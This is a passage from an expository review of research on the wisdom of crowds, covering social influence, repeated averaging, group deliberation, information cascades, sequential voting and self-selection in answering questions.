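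The arithmetic mean was too high on every question, and on two it was more than 14 times the true value, because many students struggled to find the right order of magnitude and a few guessed enormous numbers. The geometric mean was closer on all six questions, but always too low, by 12 to 55 per cent. Lorenz and colleagues therefore worked with the logarithms of the estimates, which made the geometric mean their crowd estimate. They also discarded four absurdly high entries that students seemed to have typed as jokes, to see how far the group's mean or the lines on the graph would jump.

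Lorenz and colleagues report three effects. In the first, which they call the *social influence effect*, the estimates converged without becoming significantly more accurate as a group. The diversity of estimates fell sharply in both conditions where students saw each other's answers and hardly at all in the control condition.

The second is the *range reduction effect*, in which the truth ends up nearer the edge of the group's range of estimates. To measure it, the researchers ranked the twelve estimates, counted how many lay on each side of the truth, and took the smaller number as the group's score. A group scores 6 if the truth falls between the sixth and seventh estimates, and 0 if it falls outside the range. Groups that saw other people's answers scored about one point lower than the control groups, and the drop was larger when they saw only the mean.

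The third is the *confidence effect*. Students who saw others' answers became more confident than those who did not, even though the crowd estimate had barely improved.

The second effect largely follows from the first. Suppose twelve people's guesses are spaced ten apart from 45 to 155 and the truth is 120. The mean is 100, and four guesses are above the truth, so the group scores 4. If everyone moves halfway towards the mean, the guesses run from 72.5 to 127.5 and two are above the truth. The score falls to 2, although the mean is still 100. An adviser who reported the range of guesses would therefore mislead a client more after the exchange than before it, while reporting the mean would give the client the same advice both times.

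"Undermine" is therefore a strong word for what happened to the crowd estimate. Lorenz and colleagues say in a footnote that collective error fell slightly under social influence, especially when students saw the mean. They suggest that this result depended on the questions they happened to use. The geometric mean started too low, and it rose as students moved towards the arithmetic mean on the screen, much as in the simulation by Mavrodiev and colleagues. The same feedback could have done harm on questions that people tend to overestimate. The experiment doesn't show which case is more common, because it used only six questions and the crowd underestimated the answers to all of them.

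### Better individuals, no better crowd

A few months later, the psychologist Simon Farrell reanalysed the data and drew a more favourable conclusion. In *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd* (2011), he pointed out that seeing others' answers made individual students more accurate. He suggested that it also earned them more money, and that their extra confidence accompanied this improvement.

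In *Reply to Farrell* (Rauhut, 2011), the original team did not dispute the improvement. They explained it with the diversity prediction theorem, which implies that if collective error stays the same and diversity falls, the average individual error must fall too. In the example above, the collective error stays at 400 when everyone moves halfway to the mean, but the average individual squared error drops from about 1,592 to 698. The team added that earnings could not have made the students confident, because the students stated their confidence before learning what they had earned.

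Rauhut and his co-authors worried mainly about decision-makers outside the group. Someone who consults a team of confident experts with somewhat different opinions will probably assume that the truth lies among those opinions. That assumption may be reasonable before the experts have talked and wrong afterwards, and the decision-maker may not know whether they have talked. They call this "collective tunnel vision".

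Both sides are right, but one is describing individual estimates and the other the crowd's combined estimate. A student who wants a better personal answer should look at the others' estimates, and can reasonably be somewhat more confident in the revised answer. An organiser who wants one number from the crowd gains little from the exchange and loses the spread of opinion, which would have been a warning that the number might be wrong.

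Later work suggests that the form of the feedback affects people's responses more than their accuracy. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, asked 216 people in groups of twelve to answer 42 questions, such as the population of Tokyo. Some saw between one and eleven individual estimates, and others saw only the geometric mean of the same number of estimates. Accuracy improved by similar amounts, although people moved further towards a single average than towards a list. They also gave more weight to others' answers when these were higher than their own. In a crowd that starts too low, as the one in Zurich did, this would raise the estimate towards the truth.

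### Repeated averaging

Researchers often predict where revision will lead by using a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In each round, everyone replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own estimate and those of the people they can see. A person can give anyone any weight, including zero, but the weights stay the same from round to round.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo first guess 120, 60 and 90, so their mean is 90. Ana is stubborn and gives her own estimate a weight of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each. Ben and Cleo give their own estimates a weight of 0.5 and the others 0.25 each. After one round, the estimates are 111, 82.5 and 90, with a mean of 94.5. If they keep revising this way, all three converge on 100.

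We can calculate the final answer without running the rounds. To do this, we find influence weights that add up to one and keep the weighted average of the three estimates the same when everyone revises. Here the weights are 5/9 for Ana and 2/9 each for Ben and Cleo. The weighted average starts at 100 and stays there in every round, so when the three agree, they must agree on 100. The influence weights are the leading left eigenvector of the matrix of weights that people give each other.

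All three saw the same information, and Ana has more influence only because she revised her estimate less. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021) stress in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* that a chart of who can see whom does not show who has influence, because other people's estimates move towards the estimate of anyone who doesn't revise.

The economists Benjamin Golub and Matthew Jackson used the model in 2010 to ask when a large crowd that keeps averaging will end up at the truth. Almaatouq and colleagues summarise their condition as requiring the influence of the most influential person to shrink towards zero as the group grows. If first estimates are independent and unbiased with variance s², the final consensus has a variance of s² times the sum of the squared influence weights. If one person keeps a third of the influence, that sum can't fall below 1/9, so the consensus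 of even a million people will be no more accurate than the average of nine independent estimates. The sum can't exceed the largest weight, so it shrinks to zero if that weight does.

However, this condition only guarantees that a crowd whose mean estimate was already accurate stays accurate after people influence each other. If everyone has equal influence, the group converges on the mean of the first estimates, which an organiser could have calculated without letting anyone revise. If the first estimates share a bias, so does the consensus. Revision improves the mean only if some people have more influence than others and this moves the mean closer to the truth.

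### Equal and central positions

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that this can happen by itself. In an online experiment, more than 1,300 people made estimates such as the calories in a meal or the number of gumballs in a jar. Each person answered once alone and then revised twice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three kinds of group. In decentralised networks, everyone could see the estimates of the same number of others. In centralised, star-shaped networks, everyone could see the estimates of one central person. In the control groups, no one could see anyone else's estimates.

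The crowd estimate became more accurate in the decentralised networks, although DeGroot's model predicts that the mean won't change when everyone has equal influence. The mean moved because people whose first estimates were more accurate made smaller revisions, which gave them more influence even though they had no more connections than anyone else.

For example, if the truth is 100 and two people guess 110 and 190, their mean is 150. If the first person moves a tenth of the way towards the second, to 118, and the second moves halfway towards the first, to 150, the mean falls to 134. If instead the first moves halfway and the second moves a tenth of the way, the mean rises to 166. The estimates converge in both cases, but the mean gets closer to the truth only when the person who was further from it moves more.

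This can happen even if accurate people don't know they are accurate. Jayles and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people gave more weight to others' answers the further those answers were from their own. In a crowd that is right on average, the people furthest from the rest are also furthest from the truth, so this tendency would make them revise the most. In a biased crowd, the few people near the truth are the outliers, so they may revise the most. Madirolas and de Polavieja (2015), in *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence*, note that when members of a biased crowd see each other's answers, their estimates cluster more tightly around the wrong value. They propose using people's resistance to this influence to improve the crowd's estimate.

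Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* summarises the result for centralised networks as a loss of accuracy. The preface to Becker's doctoral thesis (2018), *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, gives a more careful account, in which a centralised group's accuracy depends only on the accuracy of the people at the centre. The group improves if the central person's estimate is on the same side of the group's mean as the true answer. Since the experimenters filled the central position at random, whether centralisation helps on average depends on how many people in the group have estimates on that side.

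### Lopsided first answers

Almaatouq and colleagues made this the centre of their explanation for the conflicting results. They describe a group after discussion as

crowd estimate = ω × (one person's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (mean of all first estimates)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides. That person is a random member of the group. For log-normal first estimates, they calculate that some centralisation probably helps if the estimates are widely scattered or the crowd tends to guess too high. If the estimates are close together and tend to be too low, equal influence is better.

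People's first answers are often widely scattered. *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation* (2013) tested the first answers to 32 factual questions and could not reject a log-normal distribution for 84 per cent of the questions.

To check their prediction, Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four published experiments, including those of Lorenz and Becker. Together, the four had 2,885 people in 99 groups and produced 687 group estimates. For each question, they compared how well a normal and a log-normal curve fitted the first estimates. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting when the log-normal curve fitted better. On those questions, centralised influence led to smaller errors than decentralised influence, while the reverse was true when the normal curve fitted better. An organiser can compare the curves before knowing the right answer, since the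 comparison uses only the first estimates.

The reanalysis treats the plain average of first answers as the fully decentralised case, and assumes that any interaction can only make influence less equal. This explains a good deal, but it also makes social influence look more helpful than it is, because the arithmetic mean summarises lopsided estimates poorly, as the Zurich table shows. An organiser who has everyone's first answers can take their median or geometric mean instead, which may remove much of the same error without any interaction. Social influence can therefore improve the mean without producing a better estimate than the first answers could have given.

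### Talking instead of exchanging numbers

In the experiments described in detail so far, people saw only numbers. In a meeting they would also argue, and some would talk much more than others. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát expected open discussion to behave like a centralised network, because persuasive or talkative people can gain a large share of the influence.

This led them to a rule of thumb based on φ, the share of people whose first estimate is on the same side of the group's mean as the truth. If the dominant speaker is no more accurate than anyone else, φ is also the chance that this person will pull the mean toward the truth. Discussion should therefore usually help when φ is above one half and usually harm when it is below. The rule assumes that the speaker does not pull the mean so far past the truth that its error grows. In the earlier bead jar example, where one guess of 10,000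 raised the mean to 2,300 and the truth was 400, φ is 0.8.

They tested the rule on older data and in a new experiment with 4,000 people, each of whom answered one question in a group of 20. Half the groups spent three minutes in a chatroom, while the other half spent the same time seeing each other's estimates and revising their own. The researchers picked questions for which they expected φ to vary widely.

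When most people's initial estimates were on the same side of the group's mean as the truth, discussion improved the mean in 69 per cent of the new trials, compared with 40 per cent when most were on the other side. In the older data, the figures were 66 and 36 per cent. Groups were also more likely to improve if the person who sent the most messages started on the same side as the truth. Talkative people were no more accurate than quiet ones, so it was a matter of luck which side that person started on. The experiment was too small to test whether more unequal discussions followed these patterns more closely.

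When people exchanged numbers, the group's mean improved in 61 per cent of the older trials but only 45 per cent of the new ones, a rate statistically indistinguishable from chance. As in the 2017 experiment, groups improved when their less accurate members revised more and got worse when their more accurate members did. But the first case was not consistent enough to produce an overall gain. The claim that exchanging numbers in decentralised networks reliably improves group estimates therefore looks too strong.

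Small groups that have to agree may do better. In *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2018) questioned an audience of 5,180 from the stage of a public event. People first answered eight questions alone, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and agreed on answers to four of the questions, with a minute for each. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone.

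The average of four groups' agreed answers had an error 49 per cent smaller than the average of 1,400 people's first estimates. Adding more first estimates would hardly have reduced the error of that larger average, because most of the error that remains in a crowd that size is bias. Debate made the agreed answers less biased than the average of the group members' first estimates. On the four questions that nobody discussed, answering a second time reduced the error by less than 3 per cent.

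Debate also made estimates more similar within each group but more different between groups. As a result, averaging revised estimates that each came from a different group gave an error 26 per cent smaller, on average, than averaging the same number from people who had debated together.

However, only 280 groups, about a quarter of the number an audience that size could form, returned complete answers from all five members, and they may have been the more diligent ones. The advantage also appeared only when the researchers averaged several groups. One group's agreed answer was no better than the mean of five first estimates, and the average of two groups' answers was no better than the mean of ten. This makes the finding easier to reconcile with the mixed results of the chatroom discussions, where the researchers judged each group separately.

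Navajas and colleagues also tried to reproduce the groups' agreed answers from their members' initial estimates. They tested seven rules, including taking the median, giving more weight to confident members and giving more weight to those who resisted influence. The agreed answers were more accurate than those produced by any of the seven rules, which suggests that the groups did more than combine their members' initial estimates.

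### Working out a new answer

In *Collective problem decomposition improves the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Barrera-Lemarchand, Lescano-Charreau and colleagues (2026) moved the experiment into chatrooms and recorded the conversations to find out what such groups do. In their first study, 500 people debated in groups of four. This time, individual groups' answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first estimates, with a typical normalised error of 0.72 compared with 1.18.

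Ten trained raters scored how much each conversation used two strategies. In one, people share their first estimates and settle on something in between. In the other, they break the question into parts, make a rough guess at each part and calculate a fresh answer. The researchers call this *collective Fermi estimation*, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, known for such calculations. Groups that relied more on it tended to make smaller errors, but the correlation was only −0.20. These groups had not started with better individual estimates. Groups that talked longer were not significantly more accurate.

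Two of the conversations concern the number of steps inside the Obelisk of Buenos Aires, which has 206. One group shared guesses between 75 and 400 and settled on 250. The other reasoned that the monument was about as tall as a 20-storey building, which at ten steps a floor would give 200. Someone then proposed 15 steps a floor, which gave 300, and the group also compromised on 250. A group can therefore reach a good estimate by breaking a question down, then abandon it for a less accurate compromise.

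Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues had found only a correlation in recorded conversations, so they tested whether the strategy caused the improvement by randomly assigning 60 groups to watch one of two instructional videos. Groups told to break the question down made smaller errors than groups told to share and combine their estimates, though the effect was small and only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Their agreed answers were more accurate than 73 per cent of their members' first estimates, compared with 63 per cent for the other groups.

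The third study compared 80 people who used the method in groups of four with 80 who used it alone, writing out their reasoning. Both sets improved on the questions they worked through, with a standardised reduction in error of 0.69 for group members and 0.28 for people working alone. Discussion therefore seems to make the method more effective, perhaps because other people catch mistakes in the calculation, although the study did not test that explanation.

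This process differs from the averaging in DeGroot's model. In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) distinguishes estimation, where someone calculates the group's answer from its members' answers, from collective problem-solving, where people adopt better solutions from each other. A group that multiplies floors by steps has turned an estimation task into collective problem-solving. Its answer can fall outside the range of its members' first guesses, which is impossible for a weighted average with positive weights.

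### What decides whether the crowd improves

As long as people only average each other's numbers, a single identity determines the direction of the change. The final crowd estimate is the sum of the first estimates multiplied by their influence weights, so

change in the crowd estimate = n × covariance between influence and first estimate

Meng's formula for self-selection has the same structure, with participation in place of influence. Among Ana, Ben and Cleo, the most influential person also made the highest guess, and the group's estimate rose from 90 to 100. The new estimate is more accurate if the truth is above 95 and less accurate if it is below. In general, a crowd's estimate becomes more accurate if it moves towards the truth by less than twice the original error.

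The amount of convergence does not appear in this identity, so a crowd can lose nearly all its diversity and become more accurate, less accurate or neither. If everyone has equal influence, the covariance is zero and the group estimate does not change. If the more accurate people hold firm, the group estimate moves towards the truth. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, the result depends on which side of the mean most people happen to be on.

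Tian, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility optimization for wisdom of crowds*, work out mathematically who should stick to their first estimates when those estimates are biased. They use a variant of DeGroot's model in which people keep returning to their own first estimate, some more than others. If everyone errs in the same direction, the group's error is smallest when the least biased people have all the influence. If some guess too high and others too low, their biases can cancel. With biases of −2, 1 and 2, the group's error is 1/3 if all three people have equal influence, and zero if the first and third have half each.

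Minimising bias in this way can increase the random part of the error, since the result may then depend on very few people. It also requires knowing each person's bias beforehand. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring it on earlier questions from the same field whose answers are now known.

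## Answering one after another: information cascades and their tests

When everyone writes down an answer before seeing anyone else's, as the students in Zurich did, an organiser can go back to those first answers. A show of hands, a committee that speaks in turn or a poll with a visible tally leaves no record of independent answers. Each answer may reflect the ones before it, so an early mistake can spread to later ones.

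### How a cascade starts

In 1992, the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which this happens even though everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose that one of two options, A or B, is right, and nobody has any reason beforehand to favour either. People choose in turn. Each person has a private signal that points to the right option two times in three, and can see the earlier choices but not the signals behind them.

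The first person follows their own signal, so everyone else can infer what it was. If the second person's signal agrees with the first choice, they choose the same option. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and the second person has no reason to prefer either option. We assume for now that people in this position follow their own signal, so the first two choices reveal the first two signals.

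Now suppose that both chose A and the third person's signal points to B. Each A signal doubles the odds that A is right and the B signal halves them, so the odds are 2 × 2 × ½, or 2 to 1, in favour of A. The third person does best to ignore the private signal and choose A. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, so learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. The same is true of everyone after that, and this pattern is called an information cascade. If the first two people choose differently, their signals cancel and the third has only the private signal to go on.

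The first two signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and different with probability 4/9. When they differ, the next pair faces the same chances, so one cascade in five starts on the wrong option. The chance that no cascade has started after ten people is below 2 per cent. *Self-correcting Information Cascades* (Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, 2004) gives a general formula, in which the share of wrong cascades depends on what people do when their evidence is evenly balanced. If they toss a coin, the share rises from one in five to two in seven, because a second choice of A no longer proves that there was a second A signal.

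Making the line longer doesn't help. By Condorcet's theorem, a majority of 101 independent voters with the same signals would be wrong only about three times in 10,000. A line of 101 people who see each other's choices is wrong about one time in five, about as often as a majority of five independent voters. Nearly everyone in the line still gains from copying, since a person who joins late is right 80 per cent of the time instead of 67. But copying hurts the people behind, who never learn the copier's own signal.

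### Urns in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. The experimenters chose one urn without revealing which. Each participant privately saw a ball drawn from it, then guessed aloud which urn it was. The experimenters paid for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most rounds in which the early guesses matched. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the experiment and added versions that rewarded people when the majority was correct or when they agreed with others. They again observed substantial cascades.

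But people did not follow cascades as reliably as the model predicts. According to Goeree and colleagues, Anderson and Holt's participants went against a cascade more than a quarter of the time when it conflicted with their own ball, and nearly 5 per cent of the time even when it agreed with their ball.

Anderson and Holt's lines had only six people, too few to show what happens after someone departs from a cascade. Goeree and colleagues ran 322 lines of 20 or 40 people, with signals that were correct with probability 5/9 or 6/9. In theory, every line should have settled into a permanent cascade. A cascade started in every line, but someone later broke it in 297 of them. Of the 116 lines with 40 people, only eight kept their first cascade to the end.

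In 84 per cent of these breaks, the person's own signal contradicted the cascade, so a break gives later people information about that signal. The original model offers little guidance on how they should use it, because in that model nobody breaks a cascade. Goeree and colleagues replaced perfect reasoning with *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their expected payoff more, and allow for each other's mistakes. Every choice is then at least slightly informative, and in an endless line beliefs converge on the truth. In the experiment, cascades collapsed and formed again, and when the new cascade favoured the other urn, the change was more often from wrong to right than the reverse. In the version published in 2007, Goeree and colleagues report strong evidence that people gave their private information too much weight.

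Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, found the same tendency in data from 13 experiments. A person who wants to be right should abandon a private signal as soon as it is more likely to be wrong than right, but the average player did so only when the odds against the signal were more than 2 to 1. The third person in the example above faces odds of exactly 2 to 1, so people hesitate at the point where the theoretical cascade begins. When the better choice was to follow others against their own signal, players earned on average 53 per cent of what they could have. Weizsäcker describes this as only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

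Weizsäcker estimated from the data how likely each urn was and how reliable the signals were, although the players had been told both. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argue in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?* that this could make rational players look irrational. The dispute is about how costly and how irrational the players' behaviour was. Cascades do form in laboratories, but people need a strong reason to join one against their own signal.

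This stubbornness loses the individual money but helps the crowd. Someone who trusts a private signal too much reveals it to everyone who answers later, whereas a perfect reasoner's answer would have hidden it.

### What a lasting wrong majority requires

The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt proposed a test of whether a wrong majority can last, which does not depend on how people reason. The next person's chance of choosing the wrong option must be at least as high as the share of earlier people who chose it. Otherwise, new choices pull that share down. *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019) gives the example of an option that only 15 per cent of people would choose on their own, but that 95 per cent of the first arrivals happen to pick. If the next group's choices fall halfway between its own preference and the crowd's, 55 per cent of them choose it. If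 the two groups are the same size, the option's overall share falls to 75 per cent. Less than half of the group after that choose it, and its majority continues to shrink.

Van de Rijt applied this test to earlier experiments, including Solomon Asch's studies of conformity from the 1950s. Asch asked people to match the length of a line after hearing several actors give the same wrong answer. The participants repeated that answer 37 per cent of the time, but only 9 per cent of the time when one person in the group had given the right answer. In the urn data from Goeree and colleagues, when about 90 per cent of earlier guesses were wrong, 77 per cent of the next ones were wrong. When about 64 per cent were wrong, the figure was 57 per cent. Earlier answers clearly influenced later ones, but too weakly to keep the error going.

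He then ran an online experiment long enough to observe the correction. Participants made seven choices between two options, such as two pieces of music or two election candidates. In each pair, he gave a false head start to the option that fewer people chose on their own. It began with about 93 per cent of the displayed votes, or more than 100 votes against fewer than ten. The first 100 people chose the falsely boosted option about half the time, and the next 100 chose it somewhat less often. After roughly 3,500 people had taken part, the other option led in all seven pairs.

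Wrong majorities did last when people could not easily choose the alternative. In a separate condition, participants saw only the options that two earlier participants had chosen, and if those two had made the same choice, the computer repeated it automatically. In two of the seven pairs, the less preferred option kept its lead. Van de Rijt concludes that limited access to alternatives is more likely than an urge to imitate to keep an inferior product or idea on top. However, only one of his seven questions had a fully factual answer, and he paid people the same whatever they chose.

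### Visible votes on factual questions

Frey and van de Rijt (2021), in *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, tested questions with correct answers and found a less reassuring result. In eight laboratory sessions, groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 two-choice questions. The questions covered geometry, equations, history, art and visual puzzles, such as which of two shapes had the larger area. In one condition, participants answered in turn and saw how many earlier participants had chosen each answer. In the other, they saw no information about others' answers.

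The main analysis uses the 25 questions that most people answered correctly without seeing any votes. On these, the majority was right in 160 of 200 cases when votes were visible and in 179 of 200 when they were hidden. Majorities were right more often with hidden votes in seven of the eight sessions and equally often in the other. Yet individual votes were more often correct when people could see earlier votes.

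Yang and Grenier, in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*, use a small example to show how visible votes can make individuals more accurate but majorities less accurate. There are three groups of three people, and in each group two members would answer correctly on their own. With hidden votes, six of the nine votes and all three majorities are correct. With visible votes, suppose that in two of the groups the correct members speak first and the third member follows them, so all six votes are correct. In the last group, the mistaken member speaks first and one of the others follows, so only one vote is correct. In total, seven of the nine votes are now correct, but only two of the three majorities are.

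The extra correct votes went to groups that already had a correct majority. Yang and Grenier compare this to gerrymandering, in which a party wins some districts by huge margins and narrowly loses others.

Frey and van de Rijt also ran the experiment online in groups of 15 and 100, with 25 groups of each size in each condition. The larger groups gave early mistakes more time to disappear. Wrong majorities eventually corrected themselves on easy questions but showed no tendency to do so on difficult ones. According to the European University Institute's summary, *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), an early mistake on a difficult question was "never corrected, not even after 100 subjects".

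### Why easy questions recover and hard ones do not

The appendix by Frey and van de Rijt includes a model that explains this difference. If p is the share of votes so far that are correct, then

odds that the next person is right = odds when answering alone × e^(s(2p − 1))

where s is the strength of social influence. When the votes are evenly split, the last factor is 1 and people answer as they would alone. A correct majority raises the odds of another correct answer and a wrong majority lowers them. The tally settles where the next person's chance of being right equals the share of correct votes so far.

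Suppose s is 3 and a bad start leaves only 10 per cent of votes correct. If the question is hard, so that 40 per cent of people would get it wrong alone, the next person has a 12 per cent chance of being right. The share of correct votes rises slightly and stops at 19 per cent. If the question is easier, and only 20 per cent would get it wrong alone, the next person has a 27 per cent chance. Once 27 per cent of votes are correct, the next person has a 50 per cent chance, so the share keeps rising until nearly everyone is answering correctly.

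The table shows the share of correct votes at which a wrong majority would settle. A dash means that no wrong majority can last.

| Share wrong when answering alone | s = 2 | s = 2.5 | s = 3 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | – | – | – | – |
| 30% | – | – | – | 7% |
| 40% | – | – | 19% | 4% |
| 49% | – | 16% | 8% | 3% |

A correct majority is also stable in all these cases, so two groups can answer the same hard question and settle on opposite answers. Yang and Grenier looked for this pattern in questions that 40 to 60 per cent of people got right when answering alone. The share of correct answers in each group clustered around a single value when votes were hidden, but two clusters fitted the data better when votes were visible, both in the laboratory and online.

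However, the average influence that Frey and van de Rijt measured was too weak to produce more than one stable outcome in their model. Among the last 50 people in the groups of 100, the odds of a correct answer were about 42 times as high if all the earlier votes were correct as if all were wrong. In the formula this ratio is e^(2s), so s was about 1.9. In the laboratory it was about 1.8. A second stable outcome requires an s of at least 2, however hard the question. These figures are averages over people who differed widely in how much they followed others, but they suggest that the smooth curve leaves something out.

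In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the online data and found that the chance of choosing an answer often jumped as soon as that answer took the lead, while the size of the lead mattered much less. They also prove that an option that fewer people would choose on their own can keep a majority if this jump is larger than the gap between the two options when people have little guidance from the tally.

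For instance, suppose that when the votes are tied, 45 per cent of people would choose the wrong answer and 55 per cent the right one, a gap of 10 percentage points. Suppose also that an answer's share jumps by 15 points when it moves from just behind to just ahead, with half the jump on each side of the tie. Once the wrong answer is just ahead, 52.5 per cent of people choose it, which is enough to keep it ahead. If only 30 per cent would choose it at a tie, the same jump raises its share to 37.5 per cent, and the lead disappears. Even modest influence can preserve a mistake on a hard question, though the wrong answer may stay ahead by a small margin instead of winning almost every vote.

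Comparing the jump with the gap in appeal predicted outcomes well across three experiments. The less preferred option finished ahead in at least one group for 27 of the 28 questions where the jump was larger than the gap, and for 5 of the 29 where it was not. The comparison also accounts for van de Rijt's earlier result, because the jumps in his seven pairs were smaller than the gaps. In the online groups of 100, the less preferred option finished ahead at least once on 12 of the 30 questions.

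Some of these majorities might have disappeared in longer sequences, as Gelastopoulos and colleagues acknowledge. A running total changes slowly. If 40 of the first 60 votes are wrong and every later voter has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the wrong answer will typically still be ahead after 100 votes and lose its lead only around the 160th. Frey and van de Rijt's finding that wrong majorities survived for 100 votes is solid, but it does not show that all of them were permanent.

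### When most people would be wrong alone

On some questions, most people are wrong even without social influence. In the laboratory, 63 per cent of those who answered without seeing other people's votes thought that Helen of Troy was the wife of Agamemnon, not Menelaus. A large crowd answering independently will almost certainly get such a question wrong. If people can see earlier votes, the majority has a better chance of being right when the first few votes happen to be correct.

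The results partly support this. On questions that most people got wrong when answering alone, visible votes raised the share of 100-person groups with a correct majority from 9 to 30 per cent. In the laboratory, the share rose from 35 to 57.5 per cent, but that difference was not quite statistically significant. In online groups of 15, visible votes made no clear difference.

The model also predicts that individuals will do worse on these questions, since they see mostly wrong answers, but individual accuracy hardly changed online and rose from 41 to 57 per cent in the laboratory. Frey and van de Rijt suggest that a few early votes for the correct answer may have prompted others to notice what they had missed. If so, people were using the votes as a reason to think again as well as a guide to what was popular. The evidence is thin, however, because the researchers designed the experiments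 around the easier questions and included only five misleading ones in the laboratory sessions.

Including those five questions narrows the gap between the two conditions. Over all 30 laboratory questions, majorities were right in 76 per cent of cases with visible votes (183 of 240) and 80 per cent with hidden votes (193 of 240). Hiding the votes would still help an organiser who cannot tell beforehand which questions are misleading, but by less than the main result suggests. With a larger share of misleading questions, the advantage could disappear.

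### Voting in turn or revising together

Visible votes do less damage if everyone commits to an answer first. Yang and Grenier simulated groups in which people combine their own judgment with the votes they see, and compared voting in turn with voting all at once and then revising. On questions that most people get right alone, moderate social influence made majorities less accurate when people voted in turn, but more accurate when they revised together. One mistaken first voter can mislead those who vote later, whereas revision after a simultaneous vote spreads an error only if a large part of the group starts out wrong. Very strong influence did harm under both arrangements, and all these effects reversed on misleading questions.

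In the cascade model, people also choose in a fixed order and must choose when their turn comes, but in many real groups they can wait. Bate, Pilgrim and Mann (2026), in *Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes*, model people who all gather information at the same time and decide once they are confident enough. The first decision prompts those leaning the same way to follow at once. Those leaning the other way hold back, and everyone else can infer from their hesitation that their private information pointed elsewhere.

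In this model, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows, with no ceiling like the one in the cascade model. Individual accuracy peaks at a certain group size and then falls. People who remain undecided after the first rush tend to make worse decisions later, especially in larger groups. These results depend on everyone seeing all the others at once and drawing the correct conclusion from their silence, which the urn experiments give little reason to expect of real people.

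## Experiments in which people choose whether to answer or to edit

In most of the experiments so far, participants had to answer every question they were given. Outside the laboratory, people skip questions they find hard and don't edit answers that already look right. This self-selection should make a crowd's estimates more accurate if people can roughly judge what they know, and less accurate if the people best able to answer have a reason not to.

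### Picking the questions

*Metacognitively Wise Crowds* (Bennett, 2020) describes two experiments that Bennett published with Aaron Benjamin, Percy Mistry and Mark Steyvers in 2018. In the first, 166 online workers each looked through 100 two-choice general knowledge questions, such as which continent is the largest, and rated how hard they seemed. Half the workers had an easy set and half had a hard one. Some workers chose five questions to answer from each block of 20, while a control group answered five drawn at random. Nobody saw anyone else's answers, and each question received about ten answers on average.

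The second experiment used the easy set again with 118 new participants. It added a third group, who could answer as many questions as they felt they could answer well. In the table, the majority counts as half right on tied or unanswered questions.

| Questions | Who chose them | Average person's accuracy | Correct answers to the average question | Majority's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, first experiment | Chance | 67% | 67% | 73% |
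| | Participants, five per block | 86% | 79% | 82.5% |
| Hard, first experiment | Chance | 49% | 49% | 46% |
| | Participants, five per block | 54% | 57% | 58.5% |
| Easy, second experiment | Chance | 69% | 69% | 78.5% |
| | Participants, five per block | 84% | 74% | 76% |
| | Participants, any number | 83% | 76% | 82% |

On the easy questions in the first experiment, choice raised the average person's accuracy by 19 percentage points, but it raised the share of correct answers to the average question by only 12 points. One reason is that many people chose the questions that everyone found easy, which improved their own scores without helping the crowd on the other questions.

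The crowd gains when people pick questions they know more about than others do, and participants did this too. When they rated a question easier than the average participant did, they picked it 38 or 39 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Bennett and his co-authors also took the control groups, who could not choose their questions, and kept only the answers of people who had rated the question easy. These smaller crowds were more accurate than the full control groups. Psychologists call knowledge of one's own knowledge *metacognition*.

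The evidence that choice improves majority verdicts is weaker. Suppose 40 out of 100 people know an answer and the other 60 guess between two options. If everyone answers, about 70 per cent of the answers are correct. If 40 of the guessers stay out, about 83 per cent are, but the majority would almost certainly have been right even if everyone had answered. In the second experiment, the data favoured no difference in majority accuracy between either group of choosers and the control group. Bennett considers this measure insensitive because it scores each question as right or wrong, but it is the measure that matters to an organiser who will act on the majority's answer.

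Letting people choose can also leave some questions unanswered. When people had to pick exactly five questions per block, seven of the 100 easy questions got no answers in both experiments. When they could answer any number, they answered 44 on average, and every question got at least one answer.

In later experiments, Bennett mixed in six questions that had no correct answer, to see who would decline them. Declining these questions was a better predictor of how much a person contributed to the crowd than the person's accuracy was.

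Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected*, worry that letting people choose whether to answer will leave a crowd of experts who think too much alike to gain from averaging. They asked people to estimate how many asterisks had appeared on a screen, and gave some of them twelve practice rounds with feedback. Practice cut the gain from averaging different people's estimates, measured in squared proportional error, from 0.10 to 0.024. This gain equals the diversity of the estimates, by the diversity prediction theorem. But practice also made the crowd far more accurate, reducing the error that would remain in a very large crowd from about 21 per cent of the true number to about 5 per cent.

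### When leaving pays better

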